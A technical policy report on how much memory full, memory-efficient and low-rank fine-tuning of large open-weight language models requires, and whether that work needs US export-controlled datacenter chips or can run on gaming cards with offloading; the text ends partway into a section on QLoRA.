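# Memory requirements for fine-tuning large open-weight models, and whether export-controlled chips are needed

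## The question and the background it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which also requires releasing the training data and code. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data. Most fine-tuning is for ordinary purposes. For example, when Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it advertised that customers could run the model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. But whoever downloads the weights also chooses the data, and may have a purpose that the developer did not choose and would not have helped with.

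Published model weights can be downloaded across borders, but chips have to be shipped, and the United States restricts who abroad may buy the fastest ones. How much these export controls limit the fine-tuning of downloaded models therefore depends on whether fine-tuning needs the restricted chips. The controls can limit it if it takes a rack of datacenter accelerators, but not if a gaming card in a desktop computer is enough, regardless of their effect on the training of new models.

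A controlled chip is one that falls under ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips in the US export-control list, whether its maker sells it for datacenters or for gaming. A below-threshold card is a graphics processor (GPU) that stays outside the entry because its maker neither designs nor markets it for datacenters and its speed falls under a set threshold. The US government also restricts particular buyers, such as Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits its access to American technology, as Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

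How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are, and they are good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a common benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag could be longer.

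The answer is not obvious, because fine-tuning needs relatively little arithmetic but a lot of memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training large models with a single GPU, argues that a single server could in principle handle the arithmetic of most fine-tuning. The obstacle is memory, because the usual method loads the full model and all the data structures used to train it at once. The paper also cites a survey of 167 US universities in which only two had, on average, more than one H100 (an Nvidia datacenter GPU) per student. These chips are therefore scarce even where no export rule restricts them.

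### What happens in a training step

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. Each training step processes one batch of tokens. In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through the layers in order and predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse, using the error in those predictions to compute a gradient for each parameter being trained. The gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update those parameters.

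The number of training steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size in tokens. For example, ten million tokens take 100 steps in batches of 100,000 and 1,000 steps in batches of 10,000.

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs 144 GB for its weights alone. Training also needs memory for the gradients, the optimizer state (running averages kept for each trained parameter) and the activations (intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again). Together these can take several times as much memory as the weights.

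A model's layers run in order, so the GPU works with the parameters of only one layer at a time, which helps people with little hardware. A 72-billion-parameter model with 80 layers has roughly 1.8 GB of weights per layer, which any gaming card can hold. The other 142 GB must be stored elsewhere, and each layer's weights must reach the GPU by the time they are needed.

### Where the data can sit

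A computer can hold a model in three places: GPU memory, which is the fast memory on the card itself; host memory, which is the computer's ordinary RAM; and the solid-state drive (SSD), which is slower than both. GPUs also have extremely fast memory on the chip, but at 50 to 112 MB it is far too small to hold a model. Yuan and colleagues give typical figures for servers built around two Nvidia datacenter products, the H200 and the GH200, which packages a GPU with a processor and its RAM.

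| Place | Capacity | Speed | Cost per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | about $20 |
| GPU memory, GH200 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | about $20 |
| Host memory, H200 server | 2,000–4,000 GB | about 200 GB/s | $5–12 |
| Host memory, GH200 | 480 GB | 512 GB/s | $6–8 |
| SSD | over 10,000 GB | 5–14 GB/s | about $0.10 |

The link between host memory and the GPU is often the bottleneck. The H200's link runs at 128 GB/s and the GH200's at 900 GB/s, but these figures combine both directions, so one-way traffic gets about half. Cheaper machines have slower links. Yuan and colleagues also tested a workstation with an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, whose link carried at most 16 GB/s each way. The workstation had 251 GB of host memory, more than ten times the card's memory.

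An H200 could read the 144 GB of weights from the example above in 0.03 seconds if they fit in its own memory, but that memory is 3 GB too small. Loading the same weights from host memory takes a little over 2 seconds on the H200 server and 9 seconds on the RTX 3090 workstation. Loading them from an SSD takes between 10 and 29 seconds.

Those delays are much longer than 0.03 seconds, but they occur once per pass through the model regardless of batch size, so the same transfer of weights can serve 1,000 tokens or 100,000. With a large enough batch, the GPU's calculations take longer than the transfer, and a program can hide most of the delay by fetching the next layer while the GPU works on the current one. Offloading systems rely on this, which is why GPU memory alone does not determine what a machine can train.

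### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to its size. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits most of its parameters into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses this design.

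Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro, is an extreme case. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, it routes each token through 16 of 896 experts, compared with 8 of 384 in the earlier Kimi K2.5. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion (under 4%) are active, meaning they take part in processing a given token.

The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, because nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will use, and a whole batch uses practically all of them. If K3's router spread tokens evenly, a given expert would go unused for a single token 98% of the time, but for an entire batch of 1,000 tokens less than once in 60 million batches. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, and a narrow data set may hardly use some experts, but a person fine-tuning the model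 cannot count on leaving any out.

So a model can need much more memory without needing proportionally more arithmetic. Kimi K3 needs 39 times as much memory for its weights as a dense 72-billion-parameter model, but only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, needs 1.7 times as much memory as the same dense model and a sixth of the arithmetic. This trade-off suits someone who has plenty of RAM but few fast chips.

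### The reference models

Eight model sizes cover the range from one that runs on a laptop to the largest available for download. The small dense models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which is old but useful because Yuan and colleagues measured training runs on it. They also used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

| Total parameters | Reference model | Active per token | Weights at 16 bits | 2026 models of similar size |
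|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 7 billion | 14 GB | ZAYA1-8B |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B, dense | 14 billion | 28 GB | Gemma 4 12B |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, dense | 32 billion | 64 GB | Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.8 27B |
| 72 billion | Qwen2.5-72B, dense | 72 billion | 144 GB | Kolibri-1 78B |
| 120 billion | GPT-OSS-120B, MoE | about 5 billion | 240 GB | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
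| 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3, MoE | 37 billion | 1.3 TB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark Open |
| 1 trillion | Kimi K2.5, MoE | about 32 billion | 2 TB | Ergo |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3, MoE | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Most of the recent model names come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), a dated list of new models and their designs. These models match some rows more closely than others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, according to Brand and Lambert, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, so the 671-billion row falls between two current models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 104 billion of them active, the same as its parent model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases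 Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Newer models with around 72 billion parameters tend to be MoE rather than dense. The two models near that size in Raschka's 2026 list, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and the 68.5-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Lite, are both MoE, and LongCat-Flash-Lite has only 3 billion active parameters. A dense 72-billion-parameter model needs nearly the same memory for its weights as LongCat-Flash-Lite but does about 24 times as much arithmetic per token. Any machine that can fine-tune the dense model in reasonable time should therefore be able to fine-tune MoE models of similar size in less time, provided the software handles both types equally well.

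The 16-bit column compares models at the same precision, but the files people download can be smaller. Moonshot AI ships Kimi K3 in a format that stores most weights in about 4 bits. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the K3.1 Pro weights at 5.6 TB in 16 bits and 1.4 TB in 4 bits, and concludes that a single machine with consumer cards has practically no chance of running the model. That is right for GPU memory, since holding 1.4 TB would take 59 cards of 24 GB each. But the 4-bit weights would fit in the host memory of one large server, or on a small fraction of an SSD array.

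### Three meanings of "needed"

People who say a job needs a controlled chip can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support the others.

They may mean that the job cannot run at all without the chip. This is a claim about the hardware floor, the least hardware that can complete the job. One counterexample refutes it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence for it, because another program may succeed on the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of a 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090, although ZeRO-3 Offload, an established offloading program, ran out of memory with the same model and card.

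Or they may mean that the job cannot finish in an acceptable time. Three weeks may be acceptable to someone who wants one adapted model and knows what data to use, but three weeks per run would be too long for someone who has to try fifty data sets to find one that works. Fine-tuning often takes several attempts, so a claim of this kind means little without a deadline and a number of runs.

The last possible meaning of "needed" is that without the chip, the result cannot match what a well-equipped rival would get. In this sense the chips are nearly always needed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 after substantially more post-training, with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of domains. Even for a demonstration, LMSYS used 64 of Nvidia's GB300 datacenter GPUs for 12 hours to train small matrices added to a frozen Kimi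 K3, which raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. People with gaming cards can't repeat such training at home, but they may not have to, because Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro, and anyone who downloads them gets the benefit of its additional training. For a narrow purpose, a modest change to a strong model may be enough, in which case matching a rival doesn't matter.

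An export control can slow a job or limit the quality of its results even if it doesn't make the job impossible. Whether that counts as success depends on which outcome the control is meant to prevent.

### The running example

The test case throughout this report is fine-tuning a dense 72-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of text. The model has the same shape as Qwen2.5-72B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. The text is ready before training starts, and the model goes through it once. The job doesn't include reinforcement learning, which would also require generating text during training.

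Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million English words, or 75 books of 100,000 words each. That is far less than the trillions of tokens used in a pretraining run, but it is a lot for teaching a model one specialty.

At this size, small changes of method move the job from one class of hardware to another. At 16 bits, the weights alone exceed the memory of an H200 by 3 GB and would fill six RTX 3090s, leaving no memory for training. At 4 bits they take 36 GB, which is too much for one 24 GB card but fits on a 48 GB workstation card such as the RTX A6000. Doubling the number of training tokens would double the running time but not change the memory requirement.

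## Counting the memory for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the computer has to hold working data for each parameter as well as the parameter itself. With the standard optimizer, the 72-billion-parameter model in the running example needs between 864 GB and 1.15 TB of memory, six to eight times the 144 GB that its 16-bit weights take up. Newer optimizers reduce this to a few hundred gigabytes with little measured loss of quality, and the most memory-efficient ones need little more than the weights alone.

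### The count per parameter

Weights and gradients usually take 16 bits each, or 2 bytes. Most of the rest belongs to the optimizer. The usual choice is Adam (or AdamW, a variant with the same memory needs), which keeps two running averages per parameter, known as moments. When a training step produces a gradient g, Adam computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and moves the parameter in proportion to −m/√v, where β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers a little below 1. The average m smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so that a parameter whose gradients are always small still moves at a useful pace. Programs normally hold both moments in 32 bits, which adds 8 bytes.

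Weights and gradients take 2 bytes each per parameter and Adam's moments take 8, for a total of 12 bytes, which Yuan and colleagues give as the minimum for training with Adam. Jiang, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, get the same count for a 13-billion-parameter model, which needs 26 GB for weights, 26 GB for gradients and 104 GB for moments, or 156 GB in total.

Other sources give 16 bytes because they add a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, called the master copy, which keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. In BF16, the common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. After a thousand such steps the weight is still 1, when it should be 2. The program therefore adds the updates to the master copy and uses a copy rounded to 16 bits for each forward pass.

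The 16-byte count goes back to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which used it to explain why GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and only 3 GB of weights, needed at least 24 GB for training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts the count by name, and *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with several GPUs that share one computer's RAM, gives the same breakdown.

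Both figures are right, but they apply to different software. Updating the 16-bit weights directly takes 12 bytes per parameter and risks losing small changes. That risk doesn't always matter. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems, and it got 88.99% of the test answers right, compared with 88.91% to 88.97% with three other training systems.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reaches 16 bytes per parameter, but by counting 4 bytes each for weights, gradients and the two moments, with no separate 16-bit weights. Some software needs more. *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSpeed, a widely used training program, converts 16-bit gradients to 32 bits before the update, and cites a requirement of 4.8 TB for a 280-billion-parameter model, or about 17 bytes per parameter.

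Measured memory use varies around these counts. Yang and colleagues measured how host memory grew with model size and found about 15 bytes per parameter for their own system and 21 to 25 for others. Yuan and colleagues report much less. Their 43-billion-parameter model took 418 GB, or under 10 bytes per parameter, which is plausible if the program discards gradients as it goes. But their figure of 104 GB for 14 billion parameters on the RTX 3090 workstation is hard to reconcile with their own count, since two 32-bit moments alone would take 112 GB. For a job with ordinary Adam, 12 bytes per parameter is the minimum to plan for, and 16 is safer.

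| Total parameters | Reference model | Adam, no master copy (12 bytes) | Adam with master copy (16 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 84 GB | 112 GB |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 168 GB | 224 GB |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 384 GB | 512 GB |
| 72 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 864 GB | 1.15 TB |
| 120 billion | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.44 TB | 1.92 TB |
| 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 TB | 10.7 TB |
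| 1 trillion | Kimi K2.5 | 12 TB | 16 TB |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 33.6 TB | 44.8 TB |

These totals leave out activations. For the mixture-of-experts models, they include all parameters, because each expert has its own gradients and moments. Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 in 4-bit files, but this doesn't reduce the total, because the program has to expand the weights before training. Rounding would otherwise erase far more of each update at 4 bits than at 16.

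### Activations

Unlike the items so far, activations depend on how much text the model processes at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, went through a standard transformer layer at Nvidia and added up everything the backward pass needs from it. Let s be the context length in tokens, b the number of sequences in a pass, h the width of the model and a its number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare each token with the others. In bytes, one layer keeps:

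- 11sbh + 5as²b in the attention block
- 19sbh in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately
- 4sbh in two normalization steps, which keep the numbers in a workable range

The sum is sbh × (34 + 5as/h) per layer, so doubling the batch or the number of layers doubles the activation memory. Doubling the context more than doubles it, because attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the 5as²b term grows with the square of s. In GPT-3, at 2,048 tokens, these scores took more than twice as much memory as the layer's other activations.

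Current attention software computes the scores in small blocks without storing the whole table. This removes the quadratic term and leaves about 34sbh. Yang and colleagues therefore describe activations as growing in proportion to depth, width, context length and batch size.

For one sequence of 4,096 tokens in the running example, sbh is 33.6 million, because the model's width is 8,192. With 64 attention heads, 5as/h is 160, so the activations for all 80 layers take 521 GB if the program stores the score tables and 91 GB if it doesn't. Qwen2.5 layers differ somewhat from those in the formula. A similar count for them gives 34 to 41 times sbh, depending on the software, so 91 GB is at the low end. Either way, the activations for this sequence, which is about 3,000 words, would not fit on an 80 GB datacenter card.

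#### What gradient checkpointing saves

Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this memory use. During the forward pass, the program keeps only the input to each layer, called a checkpoint, and discards the other activations. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from its checkpoint, uses the rebuilt activations to compute gradients, and discards those activations before moving to the next layer.

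A checkpoint takes 2sbh bytes, or 67 MB in the running example, so 80 of them take 5.4 GB. The layer being recomputed adds 1.1 GB. Recomputation requires roughly one extra forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues observed 30–40% more running time. In one of their tests, the forward and backward passes through a single layer took 27.2 milliseconds with recomputation and 19.6 without it.

A program can also keep fewer checkpoints. On the gaming card, Yuan and colleagues kept one every four layers. In the running example, that would leave 1.3 GB of checkpoints, but the backward pass would have to rebuild four layers' activations from each checkpoint, which takes up to 4.6 GB if the program holds them all at once. Checkpointing every four layers instead of every layer therefore saves little memory unless the program avoids holding them all at once.

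Programs can also use spare memory to train faster. Yang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model twice on the same four H100s. When the program checkpointed every layer and moved the checkpoints to host memory, each card used 15.0 GiB. When it kept the checkpoints on the cards and stored nine layers' activations in full, each card used 76.6 GiB and training ran 12% faster. A published peak-memory figure may therefore reflect the card the researchers had rather than the least memory the job needed.

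#### The spike at the output layer

After the last layer, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. In 32 bits, the logits take 4sbv bytes, where v is the vocabulary size. Korthikanti and colleagues left them out of their approximation, which was reasonable with a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens and most other activations also stored. Qwen2.5-72B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and, with checkpointing, stores few other activations. One 4,096-token sequence produces 2.5 GB of logits and another 2.5 GB of gradients for them, so the output layer briefly needs nearly as much memory as the checkpoints of all 80 layers.

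This spike can cause a job that seemed to fit in memory to fail. Software such as Liger Kernel avoids the spike by computing the output and the error for a small part of the text at a time. Yang and colleagues used Liger Kernel where it was compatible.

| Item, for one sequence | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, with attention scores | 521 GB | 28 TB |
| All activations, without attention scores | 91 GB | 730 GB |
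| One checkpoint per layer | 5.4 GB | 43 GB |
| The layer under reconstruction | 1.1 GB | 9.1 GB |
| Logits and their gradients | 5.0 GB | 40 GB |

With checkpointing, the running example peaks at about 10 GB of activations, when the checkpoints and the logits are both in memory. The whole job then needs 874 GB without a master copy and 1.16 TB with one.

A larger batch doesn't have to increase activation memory. With gradient accumulation, the program processes sequences one at a time, adds up their gradients and updates the weights only after the last one. A batch of 100,000 tokens then needs no more activation memory than a single sequence.

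Some spare memory is still necessary. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that temporary buffers took 6 GB in one case for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also describe fragmentation, which can leave free memory in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, their training runs failed with over 30% of the memory free.

### Shrinking the state while still changing every weight

Most of the 12 or 16 bytes go to the optimizer, so researchers have worked mainly on that part. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends judging the results by whether a given machine can then train a larger model, use a longer context, or train all the parameters instead of only a few. This is the right test for deciding which chips a job needs.

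#### Storing the moments in 8 bits

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues showed that Adam's two moments could take 1 byte each instead of 4, by splitting the moments into blocks and rounding the values within each block. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues simplified the rounding and extended the savings to the weights. Their FlashAdamW divides the moments into groups of 32 numbers, scales each group by its largest value, and applies a simple function that spreads the values more evenly before rounding them to 8 bits. When the team left out this function for the second moment, a GPT-2 training run diverged.

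FlashAdamW also replaces the 32-bit master copy of the weights. The high digits of each master weight duplicate the 16-bit weight, so FlashAdamW stores the 16-bit weight and a 1-byte correction, which together give about 24 bits of precision. With 16-bit gradients, the total is 2 (weight) + 1 (correction) + 2 (gradient) + 1 + 1 (the optimizer's two moments) = 7 bytes per parameter.

In the team's test, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 75.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.1% with ordinary AdamW. This difference is well within the variation between runs, and the updates took no longer. Researchers are still trying to shrink the moments further. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), for example, redesigns a 4-bit version. Going from 8 bits to 4 can save at most one more byte per parameter.

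#### Applying and discarding gradients layer by layer

The backward pass computes gradients one layer at a time, so a program can update a layer's weights as soon as its gradients are ready and then delete the gradients. This technique, called gradient release, removes nearly all of the 2 bytes for gradients and brings FlashAdamW down to 5 bytes per parameter.

Gradient release can't be combined with gradient accumulation, which keeps the gradients in memory until the last sequence of the batch. All the sequences in a batch therefore have to go through the model together. In the running example, processing eight sequences at once would require 43 GB of checkpoints instead of 5.4 GB, but gradient release is still worthwhile because it saves 144 GB.

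In an independent test, Jiang and colleagues ran FlashAdamW on OPT-13B, an older Meta model, and measured peak memory use of 67.7 GB. That is 5.3 bytes per parameter including activations, close to the count of 5 bytes. On the same model and task, Adafactor, an optimizer from 2018, peaked at 52.6 GB. It replaces the full table of second moments with one number per row and one per column of each weight matrix.

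Their own optimizer, TACO, saves much more memory. At each step it finds the largest entry in every column of the gradient history and changes only the corresponding weight, by a fixed amount up or down. To choose that entry reliably, TACO stores 16 entries per column in 8 bits each. The whole optimizer state for OPT-13B takes 0.16 GB, and the run peaked at 27.5 GB, including 25.7 GB for the weights. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a single 80 GB H100, with peaks between 69.6 and 75.9 GB.

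TACO counts as full fine-tuning in the sense that any weight may change, but few do. In a matrix with 8,192 rows, the default run of 2,000 steps can change at most a quarter of the weights. On the easy task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, OPT-13B scored 94.2% after TACO and 95.3% after ordinary Adam. Other results were more mixed. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored only 54.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about half right. Training for 16,000 steps instead of 2,000 raised scores on two tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points.

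#### Projecting gradients into a smaller space

*GaLore* (2024) introduced another way to shrink Adam's moments. A much smaller matrix can usually capture most of a weight matrix's gradient. GaLore projects the gradient onto its most important directions, runs Adam on the smaller result and projects the update back to full size. It chooses new directions every few hundred steps so that training can eventually change the weights in any direction. LoRA also uses small matrices, but it freezes the original weights.

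For an m by n weight matrix and r directions, GaLore stores mn + mr + 2nr numbers, not counting gradients, while Adam stores 3mn. With 1,024 directions in an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the moments shrink from 8 bytes per parameter to 1, and the projection adds a quarter of a byte if stored in 16 bits. GaLore also avoids the conflict between gradient release and accumulation, because it can accumulate the small projected gradients instead of the full ones.

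Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the method at a larger scale in the follow-up, *GaLore 2*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on 500 billion tokens, and by the end it performed as well as one trained with 8-bit Adam. They also sped up the search for new directions, which had taken up to 20 minutes each time for a model of this size. An approximate method was 15 times faster without loss of accuracy. Choosing directions at random would have taken even less computation but made the model clearly worse.

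GaLore saves less memory in practice. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, GaLore used 72.8 GB per card and AdamW used 77.6 GB. In the OPT-13B comparison by Jiang and colleagues, GaLore had the highest accuracy of the memory-saving optimizers, at 95.7%. But it used only 11 GB less than FlashAdamW and processed 31 tokens per second, compared with 547 for FlashAdamW.

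APOLLO, from 2025, uses random directions. This works because it keeps the full gradient for the update and uses the small projection only to estimate how much to scale it. The APOLLO-Mini variant reduces the projection to a single direction, which leaves almost no optimizer state. The memory then consists of weights, activations and whatever gradients the program keeps.

#### Training without a backward pass

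MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use gradients. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the error on a batch, then shifts them the opposite way and measures again. It then moves the weights slightly in whichever direction gave the lower error. MeZO doesn't store the random direction, because it can regenerate it from the same random seed. Training therefore takes about as much memory as running the model, roughly 2 bytes per parameter.

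The weakness is that each step measures the slope along only one of billions of directions. In early results recounted in *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), MeZO still matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks with OPT-13B, using about a twelfth of the memory. Later comparisons are less favorable. With a 350-million-parameter model, *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports an average score of 64.8 for MeZO and 73.0 for training with gradients. The gap was about one point on a sentiment task and 18 points on sorting questions by topic.

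Several successors to MeZO try to improve its gradient estimate without using more memory. *GRZO* (2026) extracts more information from each batch while still using two forward passes, and reports 81.6% accuracy with peak memory only 0.5% above that of a forward pass. Each step takes 23% longer than with MeZO.

MeZO's memory savings depend on what it is compared with. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that, at a context of 32,768 tokens, MeZO uses up to 25 times less memory than a backward pass that stores every activation. For wide models the factor falls to about 2. Gradient release removes most of the remaining advantage. TACO used under 2 GB beyond the weights of OPT-13B, so dropping the backward pass could have saved no more than that. MeZO still suits objectives that have no gradient, such as accuracy, but few people would now choose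 it for memory alone.

#### The running example with each method

Each total below is the bytes per parameter multiplied by 72 billion. Figures marked "measured" come from Jiang and colleagues' OPT-13B runs and include activations for short texts.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | Total for 72 billion | Largest model fine-tuned | Score, against training with ordinary Adam or gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
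| Adam with master copy | 16 | 1,152 GB | – | – |
| Adam without master copy | 12 | 864 GB | – | – |
| FlashAdamW | 7 | 504 GB | 8 billion | 75.0 against 75.1 (mathematics) |
| FlashAdamW with gradient release | 5.3 measured | 380 GB | 13 billion | 95.5 against 95.3 (sentiment) |
| GaLore | 4.4 measured | 320 GB | 13 billion | 95.7 against 95.3 (sentiment) |
| Adafactor | 4.1 measured | 295 GB | 13 billion | 95.5 against 95.3 (sentiment) |
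| TACO | 2.1 measured | 155 GB | 32 billion | 94.2 against 95.3 (sentiment) |
| MeZO | about 2 | about 150 GB | 30 billion | 64.8 against 73.0 (several tasks, small model) |

The table gives the largest model in the tests described above, and no test used a model with as many as 72 billion parameters. The memory figures should still hold at that size, since they follow from simple counts. It is less certain that the quality results will hold, and the sentiment test is too easy to distinguish most of the methods.

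FlashAdamW with gradient release is the best supported of the large reductions. At a nominal 5 bytes per parameter, it would cut the memory needed for the 671-billion-parameter model from 10.7 TB to 3.4 TB, and for Kimi K3 from 44.8 TB to 14 TB. Some methods, such as the GaLore variant Q-GaLore, save more by storing the weights themselves in fewer bits.

### Errors to look for in someone else's estimate

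Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam needs 84 to 112 GB of memory. The most common error is to count only the weights, which take up 14 GB. A 24 GB gaming card can hold the weights and run the model, but most of the memory for full fine-tuning would have to be somewhere other than the card.

Leaving activations out of a memory estimate matters more when the optimizer uses less memory. When Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary AdamW, memory use peaked at 175 GiB, of which weights, gradients and optimizer state took up about 120 GiB. With FlashAdamW, the peak fell to 113 GiB, and those items took up only about 53 GiB. Activations and temporary data made up the rest, so multiplying parameters by bytes per parameter would have accounted for less than half the memory the run used.

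Confusing gigabytes with gibibytes produces smaller errors. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, or 7.4% more. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 GiB, but 7 billion times 16 bytes is 112 GB, or 104 GiB. The gap between terabytes (TB) and tebibytes (TiB) is 10%, so Kimi K3's 44.8 TB are 40.7 TiB.

Hardware labels add to the confusion because "GB" can mean gibibytes. Jiang and colleagues note that their "80 GB" H100s report about 85.5 GB. If the H200's 141 GB are also gibibytes, the card holds 151 GB, and the 144 GB of weights in the running example would just fit. There still wouldn't be enough memory to train the model with any of the optimizers in the table that compute gradients.

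## Counting the memory for low-rank and quantized fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the downloaded weights and trains small matrices added beside them. In the running example, this cuts the memory from at least 864 GB with ordinary Adam to about 149 GB, and the frozen model takes up 145 GB of that. Storing the frozen model in 4 bits reduces the total to about 45 GB. These figures exclude activations, which need additional memory.

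### The trained part

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA uses

W + BA

where B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is a small number, often between 8 and 64. The program trains A and B and leaves W alone. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training changes it. An input x passes through both branches, giving Wx + B(Ax), and the program never has to build the full-size product BA.

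Matrix A contains r × d_in numbers and matrix B contains r × d_out, so adapting a weight matrix adds r(d_in + d_out) trained parameters, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) states. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16, this adds 262,144 trained parameters, or 0.4% of the matrix's 67 million frozen ones.

One layer of the running example has seven such matrices:

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Trained parameters at rank 16 |
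|---|---|---|
| Query and output (attention) | 8,192 × 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Key and value (attention) | 8,192 × 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 29,568 | 1,812,480 |
| Total | | 2,631,680 |

Over 80 layers this comes to 0.21 billion trained parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take 3.4 GB. The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, but they still take 145 GB at 16 bits. (Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, slightly more than its name suggests.)

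Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is exactly the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each. The 1.2 TB baseline is only about 7 bytes per parameter. With a baseline of 12 or 16 bytes per parameter, the saving would be sixfold to eightfold instead of threefold.

Reducing the trained part further therefore saves little memory. Adapting only the attention matrices would save 2.3 GB in the running example. Raising the rank to 64 would add 10 GB, which is small next to 145 GB but significant once the frozen model is smaller.

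### Storing the frozen model in 4 bits

Rounding rules out training 4-bit weights directly, but LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so the program only has to read them accurately enough. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) builds on this by combining LoRA with three ways of saving memory.

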